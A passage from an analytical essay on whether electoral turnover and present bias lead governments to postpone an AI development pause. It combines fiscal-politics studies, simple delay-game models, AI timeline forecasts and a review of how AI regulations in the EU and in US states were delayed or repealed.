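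Companies appear to notice when a governor cannot run again. *Electoral Incentives and Firm Behavior* (2016) reports that American power plants spend less on controlling water pollution when a Democratic governor is in their last term, and that pollution rises as a result. The study attributes this to weaker enforcement. AI companies might likewise comply less carefully with a pause if they thought the leader enforcing it had lost interest.

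### Governments that expect to lose

Few national governments face a fixed limit on their time in office, but many know that they are likely to lose. Seiferling estimated each government's chance of losing its lead over the main opposition party in 79 countries from 1980 to 2012 by comparing the lead with the size of past swings in the vote. If a government leads by six points, for example, and a quarter of past elections produced a larger swing against the party in power, its chance of losing the lead is about 25%.

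After adjusting for growth, unemployment and the previous year's deficit, a government certain to lose ran a deficit larger by 0.86% of GDP than one certain to stay. The difference was 0.75% using a second measure of the government's lead. Governments seldom go from certain survival to certain defeat, but a rise in the chance of defeat from 20% to 60% would add about 0.3% of GDP to the deficit.

These figures support the short-horizon explanation only if deficits keep rising as defeat becomes more certain. If governments instead borrow to win votes, they should borrow most in close races, when extra votes matter most. Seiferling therefore fitted a curve that could rise and then fall. On his first measure, the deficit peaked when the chance of defeat was 48%, at which point it was about 0.7% of GDP larger than a safe government's. The curve also implies that a government certain to lose would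 run a slightly smaller deficit than a safe one, which is the opposite of what the short-horizon explanation predicts. On the second measure, the curve was too imprecise to show a peak.

Expected defeat seems to go with more borrowing until the odds of losing are about even. Beyond that point the two explanations make opposite predictions, and there is too little evidence to choose between them, because Seiferling's measure gives many governments almost no chance of losing. Using a more detailed measure based on voting in individual districts, which covered only 21 countries, he found no clear relationship between expected defeat and borrowing.

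Seiferling also found that right-wing governments saved less when their main opponents were on the left, which matches the pattern in Swedish municipal debt. Countries with a balanced-budget rule had healthier budgets, by 0.7% to 0.9% of GDP. But the rule did not significantly change how governments responded to the prospect of defeat, so it seems to have restrained secure governments as much as those facing defeat.

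Two older studies that he cites are consistent with his main result. In 18 European Union countries between 1990 and 2004, very unstable governments had budget balances about 1% of GDP worse than very stable ones. In 42 developing countries between 1963 and 1988, frequent changes of government were associated with larger deficits. In each study, however, an economic crisis could have caused both the instability and the deficits.

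### When an election is near

Another way to test for pandering is to see whether policy changes as an election approaches. Voters remember recent events better, so a government that fears them should put off costly policies before the vote and return to them afterwards. Seiferling finds that deficits are larger by 0.37% to 0.40% of GDP in election years. James Alt and Shanna Rose found that American states spent about $38 more per resident in election years when the governor's approval rating was between 40% and 60%. One would expect this, since governors with such ratings have the most to gain from a few more votes.

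The evidence on long-term policy is less consistent. *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism* (Ogami, 2024) reviews research on when democracies accept early costs for later benefits. Democracies pass significantly fewer climate laws in election years, and ruling parties in 125 countries passed fewer new environmental laws in the year before a legislative election. In rich countries, renewable energy's share of supply grew more slowly in election years. But another study of rich countries found no effect on carbon emissions, and a Canadian study found no sign that local politicians avoid investing in infrastructure as an election approaches. The number of laws passed is also a rough guide to what politicians want, because legislators who leave to campaign have less time to pass any law.

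One American study in Ogami's review found that members of the House of Representatives from both parties were more likely to vote for environmental bills shortly before an election. Those who received large donations from the oil and gas industry tended to oppose such bills at other times, but they too became more favourable as the election approached. If AI companies' donations work the same way, they would protect the industry best when voters are paying least attention.

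Several studies find that governments with little fear of losing elections do more for the long term. Petrol taxes are higher in rich democracies with less electoral competition, and electoral safety helped governments reform pensions in Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States. These policies take money from voters early and visibly, so a government needs votes to spare to adopt them.

In *Do voters' biases impede future‐oriented policy‐making?*, Cronert and Nyman (2023) surveyed 3,925 Swedish local politicians about environmentally friendly public investments. Most thought electoral competition encourages such investment, and only a small minority of those in governing coalitions seemed willing to change policy just to improve their chances in a close election. Politicians may not admit to such motives, and only 32% of those invited took part. But municipal accounts also show higher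 investment in years when competition was strong.

Cronert and Nyman suggest that voters see some of the benefit of a bridge or a park as soon as work begins. Swedish municipalities can also borrow for investment but not for everyday spending, which makes investment a convenient way to attract votes. In Portuguese municipalities, however, an uncertain election led to less investment and more spending that voters would notice sooner.

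The Swedish politicians were less willing to invest if they had to raise taxes or cut other services than if they could use a budget surplus. People generally mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain, and politicians seem to allow for this. An AI pause would slow growth, which is a missed gain, and also reduce the value of people's retirement savings, a loss they would see on their statements.

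How long a government has been in office may matter as well as when the next election is due. Johnson (2025), in *The Fiscal Politics of Turnover and Tenure*, argues that first-term governments consider correcting the budget to build their party's reputation, while those in later terms leave the balance alone or borrow more to maintain support. On that view, a new government would be most willing to accept an early sacrifice, and would become less willing after re-election.

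### From annual budgets to a single decision

The effects in these studies are mostly small. Governors who cannot run again change taxes and spending by 1% to 5%, and expected defeat adds less than 1% of GDP to a national deficit. Researchers are also more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so the true effects may be smaller. Governors who had barely won their last election made the largest changes, in a part of the budget that most voters ignore.

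Environmental spending in green states fell by an average of 6.3% in a governor's last term, but this average gives little idea of how leaders would treat an all-or-nothing policy such as an AI pause. Every governor could have cut spending by that much, or one in 16 could have abolished it while the rest changed nothing. The difference hardly matters to total spending, but it is crucial for a pause, because a slight change in willingness would alter the decisions of only the few leaders who were already close to ordering one.

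In List and Sturm's model, governors can use environmental policy to win votes from a committed minority because most people vote on other issues. A governor might adopt or drop an AI restriction for the same reason if few people noticed it. But an AI pause that moved share prices and dominated the news would become one of the main issues of the election, and pleasing a minority would then risk losing many other votes.

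Budget studies probably understate the importance of a leader's legacy. Few people will remember a governor for spending $1.71 less per resident on forests and fish, so she has little reason to look beyond her own term. A leader could expect people to remember a decision to pause AI development, or a mistaken refusal to pause it, as they would a decision to go to war, Maskin and Tirole's example. Concern for legacy could therefore make a last-term leader more willing to act on AI risk than budget studies suggest, but it could equally lead her to seek credit for rapid progress.

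A leader in a last term still needs other politicians for some decisions. A governor can loosen enforcement or change a budget proposal by herself, but a second-term American president who wanted an AI pause written into law would need the votes of legislators who are running again. Their incentives, unlike the president's, change with the election calendar. They should be most willing to support a pause just before an election if voters want AI slowed down, and just after one if voters come to fear the cost of a pause.

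## How far the models fit an AI pause

Furusawa and Lai's delay game fits a one-off project such as a bridge better than it fits an AI pause. An AI catastrophe would hurt a party whether or not it held office, and it could come before the next election. A successor could also lift an AI pause, or find that it was too late to start one. Some of these differences make waiting more tempting, and others make it less so.

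### When it pays to leave a pause to the next government

As an illustration, suppose the incumbent is sure that whoever governs next will order a pause if it does not. Write c for the cost of the pause, which falls on the party in office when it starts, and w for the incumbent's weight on a cost borne next term. Write r for the expected loss that pausing this term would prevent. Waiting exposes the country to that loss, but it reduces the cost of the pause, as the incumbent sees it today, from c to wc. The incumbent therefore postpones the pause when

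c(1 − w) > r.

Suppose the cost c is 2. Citizens discount next term's cost only because it comes later, so their w is 0.8 and they would wait if r were below 0.4. A party with an even chance of governing next term also ignores costs its rival would bear, so its w is 0.4 and it would wait if r were below 1.2. If r is between 0.4 and 1.2, citizens want an immediate pause but the party leaves it to the next government. In the original game r was always 1, so parties began to delay when the cost reached 1.67.

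To give r a scale, suppose a catastrophe would do 50 times as much damage as a pause would, which puts the catastrophe's damage at 100. An r of 1 then means pausing lowers the chance of a catastrophe this term by one percentage point. Citizens would wait if the reduction were smaller than 0.4 points, and the party would wait if it were smaller than 1.2 points.

Some of the cost of a pause may come later. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a rival that is six months behind, gets most of its early progress from what the leader has already worked out, and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If a government paused in its last year, the lead would therefore be lost under its successor. If half the cost of a pause fell in the following term, the party in the example would wait only if r were below 0.68, while the citizens' threshold would fall only from 0.4 to 0.36.

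### A disaster that hurts both parties

Furusawa and Lai use a single out-of-office weight, α, for every public cost and benefit, but modelling an AI pause seems to require two. Members of a party that has lost an election still live in the country, so the party's α should be close to 1 for a catastrophe that kills a large part of the population. But the government that orders a pause takes most of the blame for cancelled projects and falling share prices, so α for these losses may be near 0.

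The higher weight on harm does not change when the incumbent prefers to postpone a pause. If a successor is certain to pause next term, later terms are safe whichever government acts, and the incumbent already counts this term's danger in full because it is in office. The higher weight does make never pausing look worse to the incumbent. Suppose a lasting pause prevents an expected loss of 1 in every term. A party that cares about the loss only while it governs values that protection at 3, but a party that always cares values it at 5, as citizens do. The second party would accept any cost up to 5 rather than have no pause at all, though it would still prefer to leave the pause to the next government if the cost is above 1.67.

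At a cost of 3, where permanent refusal used to begin, governments therefore only delay. If both parties behave alike and the cost c is between the two thresholds, each government acts with probability (5 − c)/2c. The table compares this with the original game.

| Cost, c | Chance that a government acts if parties mind the harm only in office | Expected wait | Chance that a government acts if parties always mind it | Expected wait |
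|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 term | 3/4 | A third of a term |
| 2.5 | 1/6 | 5 terms | 1/2 | 1 term |
| 4 | 0 | For ever | 1/8 | 7 terms |

The improvement is large, but at a cost of 4 the country still waits 28 years on average, which is too long to help much if the danger is a few years away.

Shared harm matters more directly when companies develop a dangerous model in one term and it causes harm in the next. Suppose pausing now would prevent an expected loss of 2 next term. A party that minded the loss only while in office would count it as 0.8, which is below 1.2, and wait, but one that minded it in or out of office would count it as 1.6 and pause. The same reasoning applies to a leader who will never hold office again, since a catastrophe would hurt her too. But if she is sure that her successor will pause, and doesn't mind costs that fall on him, her w is 0 and she waits unless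 r is above 2.

An opposition party can survive smaller disasters, however, and may even gain from them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, and forecasters with strong records, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050. If one does happen, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, most probably through errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack. Voters would blame the party in office, so its rival's α for such an event could be well below 1. The argument from shared harm is therefore weakest for the near-term disasters that experts consider most likely.

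### How much of the danger falls within one term

The size of r depends on how much danger a pause would remove before the next government takes over. A member of the US House of Representatives serves two years, a president four, and a British parliament lasts up to five. Forecasts made in 2026 of when the most powerful AI systems will arrive range from within a single House term to several elections away.

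The earliest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. Its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI good enough to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a much later date for a different milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed.

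| Forecast | Two-year terms from January 2027 | Four-year terms | Five-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that replaces AI researchers, likely in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | First | First | First |
| AI that automates all white-collar work, 35–65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) | First | First | First |
| AGI, 25% by 2039 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Seventh | Fourth | Third |
| AGI, 50% by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Twelfth | Sixth | Fifth |

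These forecasts can move from one presidential term to another within a year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Eli Lifland changed his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Both changes moved the median date from the presidential term that begins in January 2029 into President Trump's current term.

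The November revision rests mainly on a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR concluded that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and OpenAI found only a small acceleration on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in April and May, before either company's figures appeared, and might give earlier dates now. thezvi also expects rapid progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

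All of these forecasts give dates for AI capabilities rather than for catastrophes. thezvi separates the date when a system exists from the dates when it affects the physical world, when people can no longer change the outcome, and when a takeover becomes visible. A government deciding whether to wait most needs to know when a pause would stop helping, which may be well before any visible harm. Lifland is "very worried" that humanity could lose control within 3 to 12 months, while thezvi thinks a point of no return in 2027 is possible but unlikely. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls such an early date for an overthrow an outlier.

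The choice of forecast can change r enough to change whether the party pauses. Suppose again that a catastrophe costs 100 and a pause costs 2. Suppose also that if AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives this term, there is a 5% chance that a catastrophe follows before the term ends, and that a pause would prevent the catastrophe. If the chance of arrival is 35–65%, r is between 1.75 and 3.25, and even the present-biased party pauses at once. Somebody who expected AGI around 2050 might put the chance of arrival this term at 5%, which makes r 0.25, and then even citizens would wait. The two disagree only if the chance of arrival is between 8% and 24%, when citizens want a pause now and the party leaves it to its successor.

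In May and June, experts told the Forecasting Research Institute how likely they thought AI was to kill more than a tenth of the world's people by 2030. They put the chance at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If a pause removed all of that risk, r would be 0.08 in the slow case, and everybody would wait. In the rapid case r would be 1, and only the party would wait. But these results depend heavily on the assumption that a catastrophe is 50 times as bad as a pause. If it were 200 times as bad, r would be 4 in the rapid case, and the party would have no reason to wait.

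Danger may also be concentrated in a few months. Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. He assumes that three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. A government that left office after 15 months would then face a 29% chance of catastrophe, and one that stayed for all 18 would face 75%. Gan also considers a total risk of 25%, which would make the figures 7% and 25%. These are assumptions rather than estimates, but they show that a small error in the forecast date could move most of the danger from one government to the next.

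Longer terms make governments more willing to act because more of the danger falls within each term, while the gain from passing on the cost hardly changes. Suppose pausing prevents an expected loss of 0.35 a year. A party with a two-year term would wait, because the loss prevented over that term is 0.7 and its threshold for pausing is 1.11. A party with a five-year term would pause, because the loss prevented rises to 1.75, well above its threshold of 1.24.

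The temptation to delay a pause is greatest just before an election. With three months of the term left, waiting risks a loss of only about 0.09. Citizens would still want the pause now, because delaying the cost by three months saves them only 0.03. But the party gains about 1 from waiting, because there is an even chance that its rival will bear the cost.

### Good reasons to wait

If most of the danger comes late, the best time to pause may also come late, whoever is in power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares starting dates for a 12-month pause devoted to safety research. If everything researchers learn remains useful for later models, the pause should start at once, and it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 60 percentage points. If half of that knowledge loses its value as models change, and safety research becomes three times as productive with more capable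 models, the best starting date is about nine months in. A pause at that point lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 points, only slightly more than the 44.8 points from an immediate pause.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by weighing the lives that advanced AI might save against its risk. Under many of his assumptions, developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

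A government that waits for such reasons isn't procrastinating. It can name the capability that should trigger a pause and, unlike a present-biased government, will still want to pause when companies reach that capability. The nine months in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* are much shorter than most terms of office, so the argument can justify waiting for a better model but seldom waiting for the next government.

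### If the successor can lift the pause

A future government that dislikes the pause would neither start one nor keep one. Write q for the chance that the next government favours a pause. If it does, it will protect the country whether or not the incumbent has acted, and if it doesn't, the protection ends in either case. Pausing now therefore achieves only two things. It prevents this term's expected loss, r, and it may spare a successor that favours the pause the cost of starting it. The incumbent holds back when

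c(1 − qw) > r.

With q = 1, this is the original condition. As q falls, the incumbent needs a larger r before it will act, and so do citizens. The first three rows of the table apply this formula with c = 2. The last two cover cases where the country will have no pause later unless the incumbent orders one now. They assume that the danger is the same in every term and that the party always minds it.

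| What the incumbent expects | Citizens hold back if r is below | The party holds back if r is below |
|---|---|---|
| The next government will certainly pause, or keep a pause | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| It is equally likely to favour a pause or to oppose one | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| It will certainly oppose a pause and lift any it inherits | 2 | 2 |
| No later government will start a pause, but none can lift one | 0.4 | 0.4 |
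| Nobody can start a pause later, and the next government has an even chance of lifting one | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When a successor is certain to lift the pause, the governing party and the citizens agree on whether to pause, because the effects end with the term and the odds of re-election no longer matter. Both oppose a pause unless its benefits before the election outweigh its drawbacks, so refusing one here is not a sign of present bias. If researchers learn something during the pause that also protects people in later terms, both have more reason to support it.

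The fourth row is the most favourable to a pause. An incumbent that can rely on nobody else, and whose law will survive, acts exactly when citizens want it to. In the earlier case, a cautious government paused early because it expected a permissive successor. The fourth row is a stronger version of that case because the incumbent only has to expect to suffer in the disaster, and need not care about AI risk for its own sake.

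An incumbent will seldom be certain about its successor. Suppose r is 0.5 in every term and nobody could lift the pause. Acting now is worth 0.5 to the party, and leaving the pause to a successor that is sure to act is worth 1.2. The party should therefore wait only if it thinks the successor is more than 42% likely to act. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Halting development is a bigger step than restricting a release, and the forecast covers a restriction by any of the three governments. A particular government's successor is presumably less than 50% likely to pause AI, so an incumbent relying on its successor is probably too optimistic.

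The best existing model of a policy that successors can undo is Harstad's *The Conservation Multiplier* (2022), in which governments take turns deciding how much of a forest to cut down. Conservation brings benefits every term, whoever governs, but cutting is worth more to the party in power because it can spend the proceeds. A government that expects its successors to cut has less reason to conserve, so it cuts more itself. In a rough calibration to Brazil, which Harstad calls "a very first attempt", these expectations make the total effect of a change in incentives about 3.2 times its direct effect.

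In the delay game, a party is more likely to wait if it is confident that its successor will act, whereas in Harstad's model, a government is more likely to conserve if it is confident that its successors will too. Both effects apply in part to an AI pause, since a successor that would start a pause would probably also keep one. A government that fears its successors will end a pause therefore has a reason not to pursue one at all, rather than a reason to leave it to them.

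Harstad also explains why the side that wants to log has an advantage. A logging lobby pays once for each tree, while a donor who wants it saved must pay every term. A party unsure of returning to office cares less about the donor's later payments. In the calibration, where a party has about a one-in-seven chance of holding office in any later term, raising the lobby's stake moves policy 3.7 times as much as raising the donor's by the same amount. With even odds, the ratio is 1.7. AI companies would have a similar advantage if they needed only one government to lift a pause for long enough to train a dangerous model.

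### If the chance to pause may pass

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He judges four reversible, such as the growing influence of AI companies, and six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places inspectors can't find. He considers the other five almost impossible to reverse. One is the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. Its files are easy to copy, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

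Training methods are also steadily improving. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, the same model would take about 1,200 after a four-year term at the slower rate, or a single chip before the end of the third year at the faster rate. Governments can inspect a few huge data centres, but they could hardly inspect every computer. Barnett's ratings are his own judgements, and he admits that nobody may be able to tell when the last chance has gone.

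An agreement with a rival power may also become harder to keep. In Gan's example, two countries stop developing stronger models but go on adding chips, so the longer the pause lasted, the faster a country that cheated could overtake the other. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years it would need fewer than six. Monitoring stops being worth its cost at month 18.9, or at month 31.8 if it costs half as much. Either way, an agreement signed at the start of a four-year term would fail before any successor could abandon it. Waiting to sign makes things worse if the rival gains computing power in the meantime. With as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, but the agreement needs a margin of nearly seven. The figures come from assumed payoffs, but the mechanism seems plausible.

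If the chance to pause disappears at the end of the term, the incumbent cannot leave the pause to its successor. The party in the example then acts at an r of 0.4 if the pause is secure and 0.67 if the next government has an even chance of lifting it, instead of 1.2. But a pause might also become easier with time. Some forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before a global catastrophe. An incumbent that shares this view can expect its successor to find a pause easier, but if it waits, it is betting that the warning will come in time.

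Barnett recommends measures that would keep restraint possible at relatively small cost. A party that sincerely wants the next government to pause should be willing to pay for them, as Harstad's leaders pay for green technology. In the example where r is 0.5 and a successor is sure to act, the party gains 0.7 by waiting, so it would spend up to that much on tracking chips or anything else its successor would need to pause. If a government says that the next one should pause AI but spends nothing to make that possible, it probably doesn't expect a pause or doesn't want one.

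## What governments have done with AI obligations since 2023

No national government has scheduled an AI pause and then postponed it, so there is no direct evidence on whether governments keep leaving a pause to their successors. Several have passed laws with lighter requirements, such as safety reports and audits, and some have changed the dates when those requirements begin. This evidence is indirect, because a country gives up far less by requiring audits than by halting AI development.

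A present-biased government would probably pass AI obligations that take effect later and then postpone them, while a merely myopic one would probably never pass them. If a newly elected government repeals an obligation, the most likely reason is that it disagrees with its predecessor.

The election calendar helps to show whether turnover is the cause. In the simple turnover model, an incumbent has even odds of losing each election and does not care about public results while in opposition. If it delays a cost of 100 by 16 months, it counts that cost as 93 if no election comes in between, and as 46 if one does. A party that fears losing office should therefore prefer starting dates after the next election.

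| Measure | Decided | Duties begin | In office at the time | Next election | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk AI | June 2024, changed in summer 2026 | 2 August 2026, moved to 2 December 2027 | Parliament elected in 2024 (for the change) | 2029 | One postponement |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in products | June 2024, changed in summer 2026 | 2 August 2027, moved to 2 August 2028 | Parliament elected in 2024 (for the change) | 2029 | One postponement |
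| Colorado's 2024 Act | May 2024, changed in August 2025 | February 2026, moved to 30 June 2026 | Governor Jared Polis, Democrat | November 2026 | Postponed, then repealed before it began |
| Colorado's 2026 Act | 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Polis, in his last term | November 2026 | Weaker duties, later date |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Governor Kathy Hochul, Democrat | November 2026 | Delayed start |
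| Illinois's AI safety act | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, audits 1 January 2028 | Governor JB Pritzker, Democrat | November 2026 | Delayed start |
| British frontier AI bill | Promised in July 2024 | No date | Labour government | By August 2029 | No bill |
| US executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | Early 2024 | President Joe Biden, Democrat | November 2024 | Successor revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
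| White House accord (voluntary) | 29 September 2026 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | President Donald Trump, Republican, in his last term | November 2026 (Congress), November 2028 (president) | Deadlines still ahead in early December |

### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act puts some of its heaviest demands on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI that controls a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends the compliance deadline by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for AI that is part of a product. Legislators explain in the preamble that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They also tell the European Commission to have its guidance in place on time, "to avoid further delays".

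The EU has postponed obligations under its AI Act once so far. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the regulation as the first formal set of amendments since the Act's adoption in June 2024. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* adds that the core requirements remain. A present-biased government would keep a duty but delay it, as the EU did, but a second postponement in 2027 would be much stronger evidence of present bias than the first.

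Fear of losing office is a poor explanation for the delay. The Parliament that agreed to it sits until 2029, so the new duties will take effect before its members next face voters. National governments, each with its own election calendar, also had to agree, but none could expect to escape much blame by moving a date that applies to the whole EU.

The amendments reflected the higher priority that European leaders now gave to growth, rather than simply a new majority overturning its predecessor's law. Parliament's two lead negotiators came from the centre-right EPP and the liberal Renew group, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, and a Renew member had also helped to lead the original Act through Parliament. A Council press release, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), traces the amendments to a 2024 call for a "simplification revolution" after two reports on Europe's weak competitiveness.

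Steptoe points out that the regulation leaves in force the obligations on general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. These are the EU duties closest to an AI pause. Legislators also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and the ban starts in December 2026, only months after they adopted it. The harm from such systems is already visible and few businesses depend on them, so even a government with a short horizon would have had little reason to wait.

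### Colorado's two changes of date

Colorado comes closest to repeated deferral. Its 2024 Act would have regulated AI used to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor, signed it despite "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the state then moved the start from February to June 2026, and later replaced the Act with one that begins on 1 January 2027. Polis signed the replacement less than seven weeks before the old duties were due to begin.

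The first change did not move the start date past a state election, but the second moved it past the November 2026 election, to within two weeks of the end of Polis's time in office. This timing fits the turnover model, since his successor will have to deal with almost all of the consequences.

The content of Colorado's new law is harder to explain as a delay, because a government that only wanted to postpone the same duties would have changed the date and kept the rest. Colorado instead dropped the duty of care that required companies to guard against discrimination by their systems, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, companies must tell people when AI will influence an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, and offer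 a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

Polis had doubted the original law from the day he signed it, so his reluctance didn't develop as the start date approached. That date was almost two years away when he signed, which may have made signing easier because the legislature would have time to revise the law before anyone had to obey it. The distant date produced delay in a different way, by letting the governor and the law's supporters put off their disagreement over a policy he never wanted in its original form.

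Colorado also faced lawsuits over the law from Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The state might have had to miss the June date even if its politicians had wanted to meet it.

Polis signed both laws, and Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader who had sponsored the first, also sponsored the second, so a change of party does not explain the retreat. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad bipartisan support for the replacement. The same Colorado government postponed a duty once and then weakened it, under pressure from courts, companies and the federal government.

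### State laws that begin after an election

Illinois and New York have passed laws for frontier AI developers. Neither state has postponed its law, but both chose to have them take effect after the November 2026 elections for governor.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law's disclosure requirement and whistleblower protections start in January 2027. The audit and safety framework requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's lawyers see the interval as time for companies to build compliance programmes, an ordinary reason for an 18-month delay.

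New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Hochul signed it about a year before it takes effect on 1 January, a common starting date for new laws, so the date alone is weak evidence that she wanted to keep the burden out of an election year. Compliance costs developers money, but most voters lose nothing they would notice, so these governors could claim credit for a popular law immediately with little political risk from its later effects.

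Illinois will be a useful test in 2027, when its legislators will have a full year to postpone the audits. If they postpone them even though auditors and standards are ready, present bias will be a better explanation than it is now. If the audits start on time, Illinois will be an example of a government that set a later date and met it.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won the election, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

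The British government never set a date for an AI law, so it has not needed a vote to postpone one. This makes Britain hard to classify. Ministers may want a law but keep leaving it for the next parliamentary session, in which case they are procrastinating for reasons other than electoral turnover. Or they may have decided they no longer want one and see no advantage in saying so.

The election calendar makes the delay more puzzling. A government elected in July 2024, with up to five years until the next election, had more reason than most to accept early drawbacks. A bill introduced only shortly before that election, with duties starting after it, would fit the turnover model much better than the current lack of a bill.

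### Washington before and after the change of president

President Biden imposed duties on AI companies within his own term instead of leaving them to a successor. His executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained very powerful models and to share the results of safety tests. But a successor could cancel the order with a signature, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued. This is the clearest reversal in the record by a government with other views.

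Republicans in Congress then proposed barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws*). They later cut the ban to five years and limited it to states that wanted federal broadband money, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July 2025.

In December 2025 Trump tried to achieve part of the same aim alone, through Executive Order 14365. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". None of these steps repealed a state law.

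In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

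These proposals resemble strategic debt because they would have constrained later governments. A ten-year ban passed in 2025, for example, would have bound every governor elected in 2026 and 2030. Opponents of regulation have as much reason as cautious governments to bind successors who disagree with them.

### The accord and the "brakes"

The federal government's main AI safety measure of 2026 is voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding and praised self-regulation, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

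On 3 December officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards in place, and they "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance. The deadlines fall two years before the end of the government's term, which suggests that it did not want to leave the work to its successor. But the steps require little of the companies and nothing of voters, so even a very short-sighted government could take them.

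Trump has refused anything more demanding. According to iDNES.cz, he says nobody can put the brakes on AI, and he does not share the fear that people could lose control of it. Three days after his party lost Congress, he wrote that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI, in a post quoted by the tabloid RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026). The task force the Justice Department announced that week will protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), and has no mandate to slow it.

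None of this is procrastination, because Trump has not proposed a pause for a later date or suggested that the next president should order one. He cannot run again and most voters now want AI slowed down, so his refusal also fits the evidence that leaders in their last term follow their own opinions more closely. His record doesn't show whether he is myopic or sincerely thinks that a pause would do more harm than good at any time.

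### After the midterms

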